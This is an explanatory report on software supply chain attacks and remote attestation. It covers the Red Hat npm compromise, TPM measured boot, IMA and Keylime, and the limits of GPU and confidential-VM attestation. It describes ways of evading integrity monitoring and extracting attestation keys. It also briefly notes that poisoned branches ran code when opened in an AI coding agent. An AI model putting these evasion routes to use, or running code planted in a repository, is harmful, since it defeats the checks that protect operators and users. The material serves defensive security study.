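Three weeks after the TanStack attack, attackers published malicious versions of packages belonging to Red Hat, a major supplier of Linux to businesses. This time the provenance contained a warning, but nobody was checking for it.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. It counts 32 affected packages, which Red Hat uses to build the web interface of its cloud console. Red Hat found that none of its products had shipped with a malicious version.

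The attacker could not use the stolen account to change the main branch directly, because Red Hat required a reviewed pull request. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker instead created a temporary branch, added a workflow with the same filename as the real release workflow, and let GitHub run it.

Before accepting a package through trusted publishing, npm checks the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch or the workflow's contents. A project can restrict publishing to certain branches through an optional GitHub setting called an environment, but BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not done so, because npm accepted packages from arbitrary branches. PyPI's trusted publishing works the same way.

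The packages therefore had valid provenance from a genuine Red Hat repository. But the provenance also recorded the branch each package was built from. One came from a branch named "oidc-61fff775", which existed for about a second. A user who accepted only packages built from Red Hat's release branch would have rejected that package. According to BoostSecurity, users who check provenance at all typically confirm only that it names the expected repository.

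Checking the branch would not have helped against the TanStack attack, where the malicious code ran in a job on the main branch. The check is still worth doing because it forces an attacker to use the main branch, where they must get past its protections and are more likely to be seen.

Sigstore's transparency log kept its entries after the attacker deleted the temporary branches and npm removed the malicious packages. Investigators could still match a package to the branch and commit that produced it.

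BoostSecurity recommends that projects use the environment setting. It also points to staged publishing, a newer npm feature that holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Staged publishing would have stopped this automated attack, but it is optional too, and users have little influence over whether a project turns it on.

The attacker also altered ordinary development branches so that malicious code would run when a developer opened the project in VS Code or an AI coding agent such as Claude Code. None of the measures above covers this part of the attack, because the developer would not have installed a package and so would have had no package signature or provenance to check.

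### What signatures rest on

A signature is evidence of origin only while the right people control the key. Sigstore's temporary keys are hard to steal because they exist for minutes, but an attacker who takes over a GitHub account or pipeline can obtain a new one. Access to GitHub is now roughly as valuable to an attacker as the publishing passwords that trusted publishing replaced.

Some software makers still use long-term signing keys, particularly for desktop programs. In March 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library with millions of downloads a day, after taking over its maintainer's computer. Adventures in Nodeland reports that OpenAI's process for signing its Mac applications downloaded that version, because it used a movable label instead of a pinned commit and had no waiting period for new packages. This put the signatures on ChatGPT Desktop, Codex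 and Atlas in doubt, so OpenAI had to replace their signing certificates, and older copies were due to stop working after 8 May.

Signatures also depend on mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had independently discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

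The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Their statement does not mention software signing, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on packages, drivers or firmware. Anyone able to forge such signatures in practice could sign a malicious file in a maker's name without stealing the maker's key or breaking into its build pipeline.

Pinned digests, which depend on hash functions, would probably survive such a break. The announcement that NIST's post-quantum signature standards are unaffected is some reassurance, because one of those standards is built entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256.

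Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days before their announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but wanted systems whose algorithms can be replaced easily.

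Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers may have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK. No production system was affected, but a product that can use only one algorithm would have no remedy if that algorithm failed.

A package registry can replace a signature algorithm fairly easily by issuing new signatures and updating its software. Replacing one in firmware is harder, because the public key and the code that checks signatures may be fixed in the chip at manufacture. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

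## Measuring what a machine boots and runs

Signatures and provenance help an operator choose which files to install, but they don't show that a server is running those files. Someone may have altered its firmware before delivery or later replaced the kernel on its disk. To check, the operator can have each stage of the startup record the next stage's digest in the TPM, where later software cannot rewrite it, and then request a signed copy of the record from the machine.

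### The chain of measurement

On a server with a TPM, the startup goes roughly as follows.

1. A small piece of startup code runs first. It computes the digest of the main UEFI firmware, sends it to the TPM and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware measures the bootloader and some of its own settings, including the list of signing keys it accepts, and starts the bootloader.
3. The bootloader measures the kernel and the kernel's startup options, and starts the kernel.
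4. The kernel measures programs and libraries as they load, if the operator has turned this on.

Each stage measures the next before starting it, so a component cannot interfere with its own measurement. An altered kernel could send the TPM a false digest of itself, but by then the bootloader has already sent the true one, and the kernel cannot remove it.

An intruder who wants to stay hidden therefore has to change a component after its measurement, or change something earlier in the chain. The chain begins with the startup code in step 1, called the root of trust for measurement, and no earlier component can check that code. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements. If an intruder controls the startup code, the TPM stores and later signs whatever digest that code sends.

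*BootKeeper* (2019), which presents a tool for checking firmware images, cites two demonstrations of this problem, the "tick" and "flea" attacks. In both, altered firmware could send the TPM the digests of the maker's original firmware. *BootKeeper* also describes firmware that measures only part of its own code. The TPM holds no record of malicious code in the unmeasured part, which the maker may have left out by mistake.

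Makers can put the startup code in the processor or in read-only memory, where an implant such as LoJax could not rewrite it. But another component may still run before that code. In an example from *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, the BMC loads the processor's microcode and the UEFI firmware before the firmware measures the bootloader. An implant in that BMC would be active before the first measurement, so the operator needs separate evidence about the BMC.

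### The register rule

The TPM stores measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). The current standard, TPM 2.0, defines 24 of them. When the machine powers up, the registers used for booting return to a fixed starting value, usually zero. After that, software cannot write a value into them directly. It can only send a digest, which the TPM combines with the existing value:

> new register = *H*(old register followed by the component's digest)

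A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. In place of a real hash function, it uses

> new register = (31 × old register + digest) mod 997,

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. Suppose the firmware has digest 120, the bootloader 455 and the kernel 610. The register starts at 0, so the firmware's digest makes it 120. The bootloader's digest gives 31 × 120 + 455 = 4,175, which leaves a remainder of 187. The kernel's digest gives 31 × 187 + 610 = 6,407, which leaves 425.

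| Startup | Digests in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 120, 455, 610 | 120, 187, **425** |
| Altered bootloader | 120, 456, 610 | 120, 188, **456** |
| First two measurements swapped | 455, 120, 610 | 455, 267, **911** |
| Bootloader not measured | 120, 610 | 120, **342** |

Changing the bootloader's digest by 1 changes the final value from 425 to 456. (The altered digest is also 456, by coincidence.) The order of the components matters because each step multiplies everything before it by 31. Leaving one out also matters because it removes one of those steps.

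With the toy function, an intruder who altered the bootloader could easily hide it by also changing the kernel so that its digest was 579, which would return the register to the expected value of 425. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Suppose the supplier altered the bootloader before releasing it. The supplier starts a test machine, reads 456 from the register and publishes 456 as the reference value. Every customer's machine then reports 456 and passes, while a machine with the clean bootloader reports 425 and fails. The TPM and the verifier have both worked correctly, but the register rule cannot detect the alteration because it shows only whether the machine started the components that the supplier measured.

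### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, the firmware checks the bootloader's signature against its list of accepted keys and runs the bootloader only if the check passes. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel. Measured boot records what started but doesn't block anything, so whoever reads the record must judge whether what started was acceptable.

The BlackLotus malware described earlier shows why an operator might want both secure boot and measured boot. After the malware added its makers' key to the list of accepted keys, secure boot accepted its bootloader. Measured boot would still have recorded the bootloader's digest, which would not have matched any honest verifier's reference values. This record can also expose an old, correctly signed version of boot software with a known flaw, which secure boot accepts until someone revokes it.

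Measured boot achieves little unless someone checks the measurements. An altered machine still starts normally, and the operator won't see the evidence in its registers without requesting it.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes sealing, which lets the TPM use the record to control access to secrets on the machine itself. The operator ties a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, to chosen register values, and the TPM releases the secret only when the registers match. An altered machine could then start but not read its disk. A legitimate firmware update also changes the registers, so an operator who forgets to reseal the key first can lock a healthy server out of its data.

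### Programs that start after the kernel

Before a server answers its first request, it loads thousands of files that the boot chain doesn't measure. Linux can extend the chain to these files with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which is now part of the kernel. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues developed IMA at IBM and described it in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2004).

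When a program starts or loads a shared library, IMA computes a digest of the program or library file. It then adds an entry to a log in memory and extends one of the TPM's registers, usually PCR 10, with the same measurement. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, the log's first entry is a digest of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the log to the preceding boot.

A policy determines which files IMA measures. If the operator doesn't choose one at startup or load one later, there may be no rules at all, and IMA then measures nothing. IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* lists the rules of a built-in policy called "tcb", short for trusted computing base. It measures:

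- every program that starts and every library that a program loads as code
- every file that the administrator account, root, opens for reading
- every kernel module, and firmware that the kernel loads into devices
- any new IMA policy

The tcb policy skips several file systems. Most contain only information that the kernel generates. But the policy also skips tmpfs, an in-memory file system that Linux uses for temporary files, so an intruder can copy a program there and run it without leaving an entry in the log.

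The policy covers AI models only incidentally. IMA measures a model file when the inference engine opens it, but only if the engine runs as root, as programs in containers often do. An operator can add a rule for model files, but must then wait while the kernel reads and hashes what may be several hundred gigabytes.

IMA's documentation advises against measuring everything. The TPM is slow, and files that change often, such as logs and databases, have no approved digest to compare with. Each entry in the measurement log can take about 300 bytes. A machine might have 5,000 entries after startup and eventually 100,000, or about 30 megabytes, which is small for a server. A badly chosen policy can produce millions of entries.

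A separate feature, IMA-Appraisal, works like secure boot for ordinary files. It compares a file's digest or signature with one stored alongside the file and denies access if the check fails. It needs neither a TPM nor a remote verifier. It does not check file names, so someone could give the program that moves files the name of the program that deletes them, and it would still pass. The measurement log does record names, so a verifier might notice the change.

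### The signed report and the verifier

A compromised server cannot be relied on to describe its own condition. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Remote attestation deals with it by having the TPM sign the registers with a private key that never leaves the TPM. The signed report, called a quote, has the form

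> quote = Sign(*ak*, register values and *n*),

where *ak* is the TPM's private attestation key and *n* is a random number that the verifier has just chosen. Without *n*, an intruder could save a quote from before the attack and send it again whenever the verifier asked.

Keylime implements this with an agent on each server and a registrar and verifier running elsewhere. The sequence below combines the accounts in *PRA-TLS* and *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023).

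1. When a server joins, the registrar uses a certificate from the TPM's maker to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.
2. The verifier sends the agent a fresh *n* and a list of the registers it wants.
3. The agent returns the TPM's quote, the boot log and the IMA log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and *n*.
5. The verifier recomputes the registers from the logs. If an intruder has deleted, changed or reordered an entry, the result differs from the signed values, as in the toy example.
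6. The verifier compares the digests in the logs with its reference values.
7. If the server fails, the verifier sends out a revocation notice so that other systems can stop dealing with it.

The verifier repeats steps 2 to 6 at intervals. It needs to process only the log entries that are new since the last quote.

The logs also keep the list of reference values short. Suppose an operator approves three versions of the firmware, four of the bootloader and five of the kernel. These can produce 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 different final register values. With the logs, the verifier can check each component separately and needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 digests.

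A compromised server could forward the verifier's challenge to a clean server and return that server's genuine quote as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore treat device identity as inseparable from attestation, and the operator needs a reliable record of which TPM is in which server.

The RATS attestation architecture of Birkholz and colleagues gives names to the parties involved. The examples in the table are for an AI data centre that uses Keylime.

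| RATS role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | A GPU server with a TPM and the Keylime agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing key | The TPM's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected digests | The server maker for firmware, the Linux distributor for the kernel |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against the expected digests and a policy | The Keylime verifier, on a separate machine |
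| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | A service that releases the key to an encrypted model |

One company can have several of these roles. Fedorkow and colleagues expect a network device's manufacturer to be both endorser and reference value provider, although the verifier's owner can choose someone else. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), a draft format for publishing reference values, also allows values from distributors and the device's owner. An owner who computes values independently is less exposed to a supplier who publishes 456, but only if the owner has a clean bootloader to compute them from.

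Fedorkow and colleagues also exclude from their scope virtual machines and containers, equipment that a user assembles from several vendors' parts, and changes to memory while programs run. Most AI clusters have at least one of these. Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2025) have since extended IMA and Keylime to containers in *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*. Their design lets each customer on a shared server check its own container without seeing anyone else's, and they report that delays stay low however many containers are running.

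### NIST's guidance on firmware and deliveries

An operator can learn from attestation that a server's firmware is wrong, but still has to repair it. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) recommends that makers protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect the changes that happen anyway, and provide a quick and secure way to recover.

The firmware implants described earlier show why a server needs protection, detection and recovery. LoJax exploited weak write protection, MoonBounce was hard to detect, and iLOBleed blocked the updates that should have removed it. A mechanism that restores firmware has to be out of the implant's reach, or the implant can block it too.

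The guidelines are meant for makers of computers and components, but Regenscheid also suggests that administrators use them when deciding what to buy. AI operators will probably use them mainly for this, because they can ask for these protections in a contract but can rarely add them to a finished server.

NIST's guide to checking delivered devices covers the period before the operator's first measurement. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) lists counterfeiting and tampering among the risks it addresses. The buyer's tools compare the components in the delivered machine with the maker's cryptographically protected description of them. *Supply Chain Assurance* (Grayson, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) extends the checks to later stages of the device's life, which would help an operator who sends servers out for repair.

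A delivery check of this kind can detect a network card that someone swapped in at a warehouse, but not one that was already malicious when the manufacturer described it.

### Speed

Attestation is fast enough to use on working servers. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measured the cost of IMA by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that opens many files and starts many programs. The compilation ran as root, under a policy that measured every program and every file that root read, but IMA caused no noticeable slowdown. The test did not include loading a very large model, where hashing the file could take much longer than the rest of IMA's work.

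The same researchers also ran a script that was missing from Keylime's list of approved files. Keylime detected it in under a second and revoked the server's network keys, which cut the server off after about three seconds. LiteLLM's malicious releases collected credentials as soon as they ran, so three seconds might be too late to prevent a theft, but cutting off the server would limit what an intruder could do next.

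Producing a new quote for every connection is much slower. In Sasaki and colleagues' prototype, opening an ordinary encrypted connection took a median of 2.8 milliseconds, compared with 1,301 milliseconds when it included fresh evidence about the program and the machine. Generating a new key, which a better design might avoid, took about 170 milliseconds of that. The delay hardly matters for a check every few minutes, but it would be hard to accept each time a user connected to an inference service.

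### Interpreted and generated code

IMA works best for compiled programs, which the kernel starts from files with a fixed digest. Much AI software is written in Python, so the kernel starts the Python interpreter, which then reads the script files.

IMA measures a script as a program when a user starts it directly, but if the user starts Python and gives it the script's name, IMA measures only the interpreter unless another rule covers the script. The tcb policy covers such a script only when root reads it. The malicious path file in both LiteLLM attacks could go unmeasured for the same reason. On a server where Python ran under an ordinary account, the log would have shown a genuine copy of Python and nothing unusual.

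Linux developers began to close the gap in version 6.14, which lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether it may run a script. IMA measures the script during this check. This works only with interpreters whose developers add the check. The Cisco AI server described earlier runs kernel 6.8, which predates the feature.

Some code never exists as a file, so IMA cannot hash it. *PS-UIE* (2026) explains that a Linux program can allocate empty memory, write instructions into it and run them, and that both just-in-time compilers and malware do this. AI frameworks also compile parts of a model on the server. If they save the result to disk, IMA can measure it, but no supplier has published a digest to compare it with because the code is new.

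### Code that changes after its measurement

A register records a component's state at the time of measurement. In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008), Bratus, D’Cunha and colleagues showed that with sufficient privileges on a machine, they could alter code and data in memory after the measurement without changing the registers. The TPM would have continued to sign a clean report. IMA would not detect Eclypsium's change to a running model's weights for the same reason, and IMA's documentation puts memory attacks outside its scope.

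Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) found a way to run a malicious file even though IMA recorded the correct digest. IMA reads a whole file to compute its digest, and Linux normally keeps the contents in memory, so the program that starts is the one IMA read. If the file doesn't fit in the available memory, Linux rereads parts of it from the disk without involving IMA. A drive with altered firmware or a compromised storage server might exploit this by returning clean data the first time and malicious data the second.

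The attack matters for AI because model files are among the largest files a server reads. Many operators also keep models in cloud storage that Linux presents as an ordinary folder, often through a mechanism called FUSE. According to IMA's documentation, a FUSE file system may return different data when a file is read again. Operators can set IMA-Appraisal to reject all files from such file systems, but then any model stored there and subject to appraisal would fail to load.

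IMA skips files it has already measured. If an administrator replaces a flawed program with a patched one and an intruder later restores the old version, IMA may add no new log entry until the machine restarts. A verifier that reads only new entries would miss the change.

Sasaki and colleagues summarise tests by Ruffin and colleagues (2025), who identified five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade detection by IMA and Keylime. Some gaps come from policy, because operators often configure Keylime to ignore certain folders, such as those for temporary files. An intruder can run a program once in an ignored folder, where IMA logs it but Keylime ignores the entry, and then move it elsewhere on the same file system. IMA does not log the program again after the move because it has already measured the file.

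Researchers have extended IMA in many directions since 2004. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews extensions that include separate logs for containers and measurement of text files that IMA normally leaves out. All the extensions it reviews depend on an intact kernel, because the kernel does the measuring. An intruder who takes over the kernel can stop new entries from being added, but the entries already in the TPM remain. If the intruder's first program started as a measured file, its digest stays on record until the next restart.

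A different approach is to inspect programs while they run. Pendergrass and McGill (2013) describe a technique, developed with the US National Security Agency, that periodically collects evidence about a running program's state for a separate component to evaluate. This can find changes in memory that IMA misses. But a running program's memory also changes legitimately, so a single digest is not enough, and the checker needs a description of acceptable states. The technique may also miss a change that an intruder makes and undoes between two inspections.

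There is still no agreed standard for this kind of continuous checking. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from two companies and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. It was published for public comment in May 2026, and the comment period ended on 31 August.

### False alarms and the upkeep of reference values

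Legitimate updates cause false alarms. When a server installs a new version of a library from its Linux distributor, its next report contains a digest that the verifier doesn't have. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that the verifier cannot distinguish an update from an intruder's change to the file. In Ruffin and colleagues' tests of Keylime, unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail verification. If the verifier also revokes network keys automatically, a routine security patch could disconnect a server in the middle of a training run.

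The obvious remedy is to update the reference values before updating the servers. Keylime has a tool that generates a policy, which in its simplest form is a list of approved file digests. The operator has to run the tool for every planned change, test the new policy and keep the old digests until every server runs the new version. In *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Sturmann and Peters (2025), who work on these tools at Red Hat, still counted policy generation and update handling among the gaps that make attestation hard to use.

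*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* proposes a repository that supplies updates together with signed digests. The verifier can then accept any file with a valid signature, so it doesn't need a new list of accepted digests for each release. But as with signatures in general, whoever controls the repository's signing key can get any file accepted.

Operators can also generate policies automatically from each new set of packages, which Sasaki and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the problems Ruffin and colleagues found. This avoids most false alarms, but the resulting policies approve whatever the packages contain. *Kettle* (2026), which uses attestation to verify software builds, notes that a list of accepted measurements must itself come from a trustworthy source. A policy generated from PyPI during the October attack would have approved LiteLLM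 1.107.0.

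## Attestation of GPUs, management controllers and confidential virtual machines

An AI server's TPM receives measurements only from software that starts on the main processor. An implant in the firmware of a GPU, network card, drive or management controller can therefore leave the TPM's registers unchanged. Each of these devices has to measure its own firmware and sign a report with its own key.

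### How a device derives its identity

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives a device an identity without a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes both the DICE specification and the TPM standard. A device needs only a secret number and a short piece of startup code that nobody can change after manufacture. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes what this code does each time the device powers up.

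1. It computes a digest of the first firmware, and collects the device's security settings and a digest of the keys that may approve firmware.
2. It mixes these values with the device secret to produce a new secret.
3. It derives a signing key from each secret, and uses the device's key to certify the firmware's key.
4. It locks the device secret, then passes the new secret and the certificate to the firmware.

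Leaving out some optional inputs, the second step is

> new secret = KDF(device secret, *H*(firmware digest, settings, approval keys)),

where KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and other data into a new secret and cannot in practice be run backwards. The firmware can repeat the calculation for the next program, using its own secret in place of the device secret.

If someone alters the firmware, the device produces a different secret and therefore a different signing key. The altered firmware never receives the clean version's secret, so it cannot sign as the clean version.

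This protection depends on how the device secret was created and handled in the factory. In one method Google allows, the manufacturer generates the secret on separate equipment, writes it into the chip and destroys the original. Anyone who kept a copy could calculate the signing key for any firmware and forge a clean report. A buyer cannot tell from the finished device whether a copy exists. Google also allows a chip to generate part of the secret internally, which makes copying harder.

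A component uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to request certificates and signed measurements from another component. wolfSSL's *Caliptra* describes SPDM as the protocol for asking a machine to identify itself. A compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) that relays the signed response can withhold it but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

### Caliptra and the BMC

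Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that holds the device secret and signs the measurements. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance specification, *Caliptra*, covers processors, GPUs, network cards and drives, and version 2.0 extended it to BMCs and power supplies. The rest of the chip must send Caliptra a measurement of the code and settings it starts with. The settings matter because a debug mode can let an operator read a customer's unencrypted data.

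A BMC with this design would have exposed the change in the Cloudborne test, because the altered firmware would have produced a different digest whatever version number it reported. It would also have exposed iLOBleed, which falsely reported that updates had succeeded, because the measurement takes place before the firmware starts. But the digest stays the same if an intruder exploits a flaw in a running BMC without changing its stored firmware.

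Caliptra can also require two signatures on firmware, one from the maker and one from the device's owner, so someone who steals the maker's key cannot install an update without the owner's signature. According to CHIPS Alliance, version 2.1 supports post-quantum signatures, which is useful because a signature check in a finished chip is hard to replace.

Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, and chip makers are supposed to use them unmodified. The specification does not cover how a factory turns the design into silicon or protects the device secrets during manufacture. An operator with a finished chip has no easy way to confirm that it contains the published circuit.

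### NVIDIA's GPU report, step by step

NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. In this mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor and can prove which firmware it runs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a server with several GPUs from the newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the traffic between them. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* describes encryption across a whole rack in the next generation, Rubin.

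NVIDIA has published few details of how confidential computing mode works inside the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver. They believe Blackwell can start one of the GPU's internal processors differently. NVIDIA's verification service handles both generations and the switches that connect GPUs, according to Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*. The account of the H100 below comes from Gu and colleagues.

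1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code inside it authenticates the firmware. The GPU then mixes its fused secret with the firmware's measurements to derive an attestation key, much as in DICE, and certifies it with the identity key.
3. A verifier program retrieves the certificates and checks them against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
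4. The verifier sends a random number and receives a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with the digest of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier reads the driver and startup firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching reference manifests from NVIDIA. These are signed files that list the accepted values.
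6. The verifier compares the measurements with the manifests. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
7. If every check succeeds, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the manifest service, the company generates the manifests when it builds the driver and the startup firmware. The measurements cover hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware after startup and some settings that can change while the GPU runs.

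The verifier can run on the customer's machine or in NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes the cloud version, which compares the values and returns a signed result. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result also shows whether secure boot and debugging are on. A customer who runs the verifier locally doesn't have to trust NVIDIA to make the comparison, but still depends on NVIDIA for the rest, as with NVIDIA's network cards.

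### What the GPU report leaves out

NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the part of the GPU driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, despite the name "driver manifest". In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explains that the measurements cover the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, and that something else has to measure the driver itself. If nothing does, the gap is serious, because the kernel driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU.

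| Component | Covered by the GPU report? | What has to cover it instead |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's startup firmware, fuses and settings | Yes | – |
| Firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Yes | – |
| The GPU driver in the kernel | No | Measurement of the virtual machine or operating system |
| CUDA libraries, inference engine and model file | No | Measurement of the system image, or of each file as it loads |
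| BMC and network cards | No | Each device's own report |

The same developer asked whether outsiders could reproduce NVIDIA's expected values without querying a GPU, but the reply contained no method for doing so. A customer can therefore confirm that a GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved, but cannot derive the approved values from source code.

Attestation also provides little evidence of how well the GPU protects itself afterwards. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host, where an attacker might be. Turning on confidential mode reduced the share of fields that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. This showed that the firewall was working, but public documentation does not explain what the remaining fields do. They also found that some control information travelled unencrypted in shared memory. An attacker could change it to repeat, reorder or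 drop commands to the GPU, but not to rewrite their contents. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Confidential mode would make it much harder to change a model's weights in memory, as Eclypsium did in its demonstration. It prevents other devices from directly accessing the protected virtual machine's private memory and prevents the host from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory.

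### Confidential virtual machines

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and many can share one server under a program called a hypervisor. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and keeps the hypervisor and the cloud provider's staff out of it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

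AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX both measure a virtual machine's initial contents and sign a report containing that measurement and the processor's firmware versions. Customers who built the system image can compute much of the expected measurement, which they cannot do for a GPU. However, cloud providers often supply the virtual firmware that starts the image, and the launch measurement doesn't cover programs that the virtual machine loads later.

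On AMD processors, a small security processor signs the report with a key that depends on its firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD stops old firmware from posing as new. The chip starts with a root seed *s* and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer versions. For firmware version *v*, between 0 and 255, the value is

> *sᵥ* = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to *s*.

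Version 10 receives a value that the chip has hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives one hashed 244 times. Version 11 can hash its value once more to get version 10's, but version 10 cannot reverse the hash to get version 11's. As long as *s* stays secret, an attacker who breaks into version 10 cannot sign as version 11. The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware.

Intel's protection depends on a software component called the TDX module. Google reviewed version 1.5 of the module in 2025 and found vulnerabilities in the release then in production use. Intel told Google that it had fixed all of them by the time the review was published. Customers still have to reject attestation reports from older versions.

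An AI service in a confidential virtual machine needs at least two attestation checks. In the arrangement Intel documents, Intel's service checks the virtual machine and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. An attacker might try to combine a genuine report from one server's GPU with a virtual machine on another server. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a design that ties the GPU's report to the virtual machine by including the report in the data Intel's processor signs.

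In a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, cited in *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security*, 84% of respondents reported problems validating attestation.

### A service that publishes its measurements

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or computer. Apple records the measurements of each production release in a public transparency log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it.

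In October 2024 Apple opened the system to outside examination by publishing a security guide, the source code of some security components, and tools for running a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. It also offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

Outsiders can confirm that a release they download matches an entry in the log, and they can study how it behaves. Apple would also have to log any secret version before that version could read users' requests. But Apple did not publish all of the source, so researchers have to examine much of the system as binaries. They also cannot inspect the servers in Apple's data centres, so they rely on Apple's chips to measure the software accurately and on Apple to certify only genuine chips.

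Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, also relies on attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found Private Processing vulnerable to a diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects the user's connection from the intended server to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the related relay attack, in which the user checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one.

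Ordinary attestation identifies the software but not where it runs or which organisation controls the machine. This limitation matters more because the processor cannot protect its keys from someone with physical access to it.

### Attacks on signing keys and signature checks

BadRAM, published by European researchers in December 2024, targeted AMD's SEV-SNP. A memory module contains a chip that reports the module's size to the processor. The researchers made the chip report twice the true size, so that two addresses led to the same memory location. This let them bypass the memory protection and make an altered virtual machine pass attestation. The attack generally needs brief physical access. AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at startup.

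In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions. Unmitigated Risk attributes the flaw to an insecure hash function, which allowed malicious microcode to load on servers using SEV-SNP. An attacker needed administrator access to the host but no physical access. AMD fixed the flaw with updates, and customers can require the fixed version when they check attestation reports.

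Later in 2025, two attacks targeted the wires between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM placed a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes AMD's new check, then creates duplicate addresses. *TEE.fail* used an interposer to observe encrypted data in newer DDR5 memory. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

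TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from Intel machines that Intel's own attestation rated as fully up to date. It also ran GPU work outside any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, by forging evidence from the main processor without breaking the GPU.

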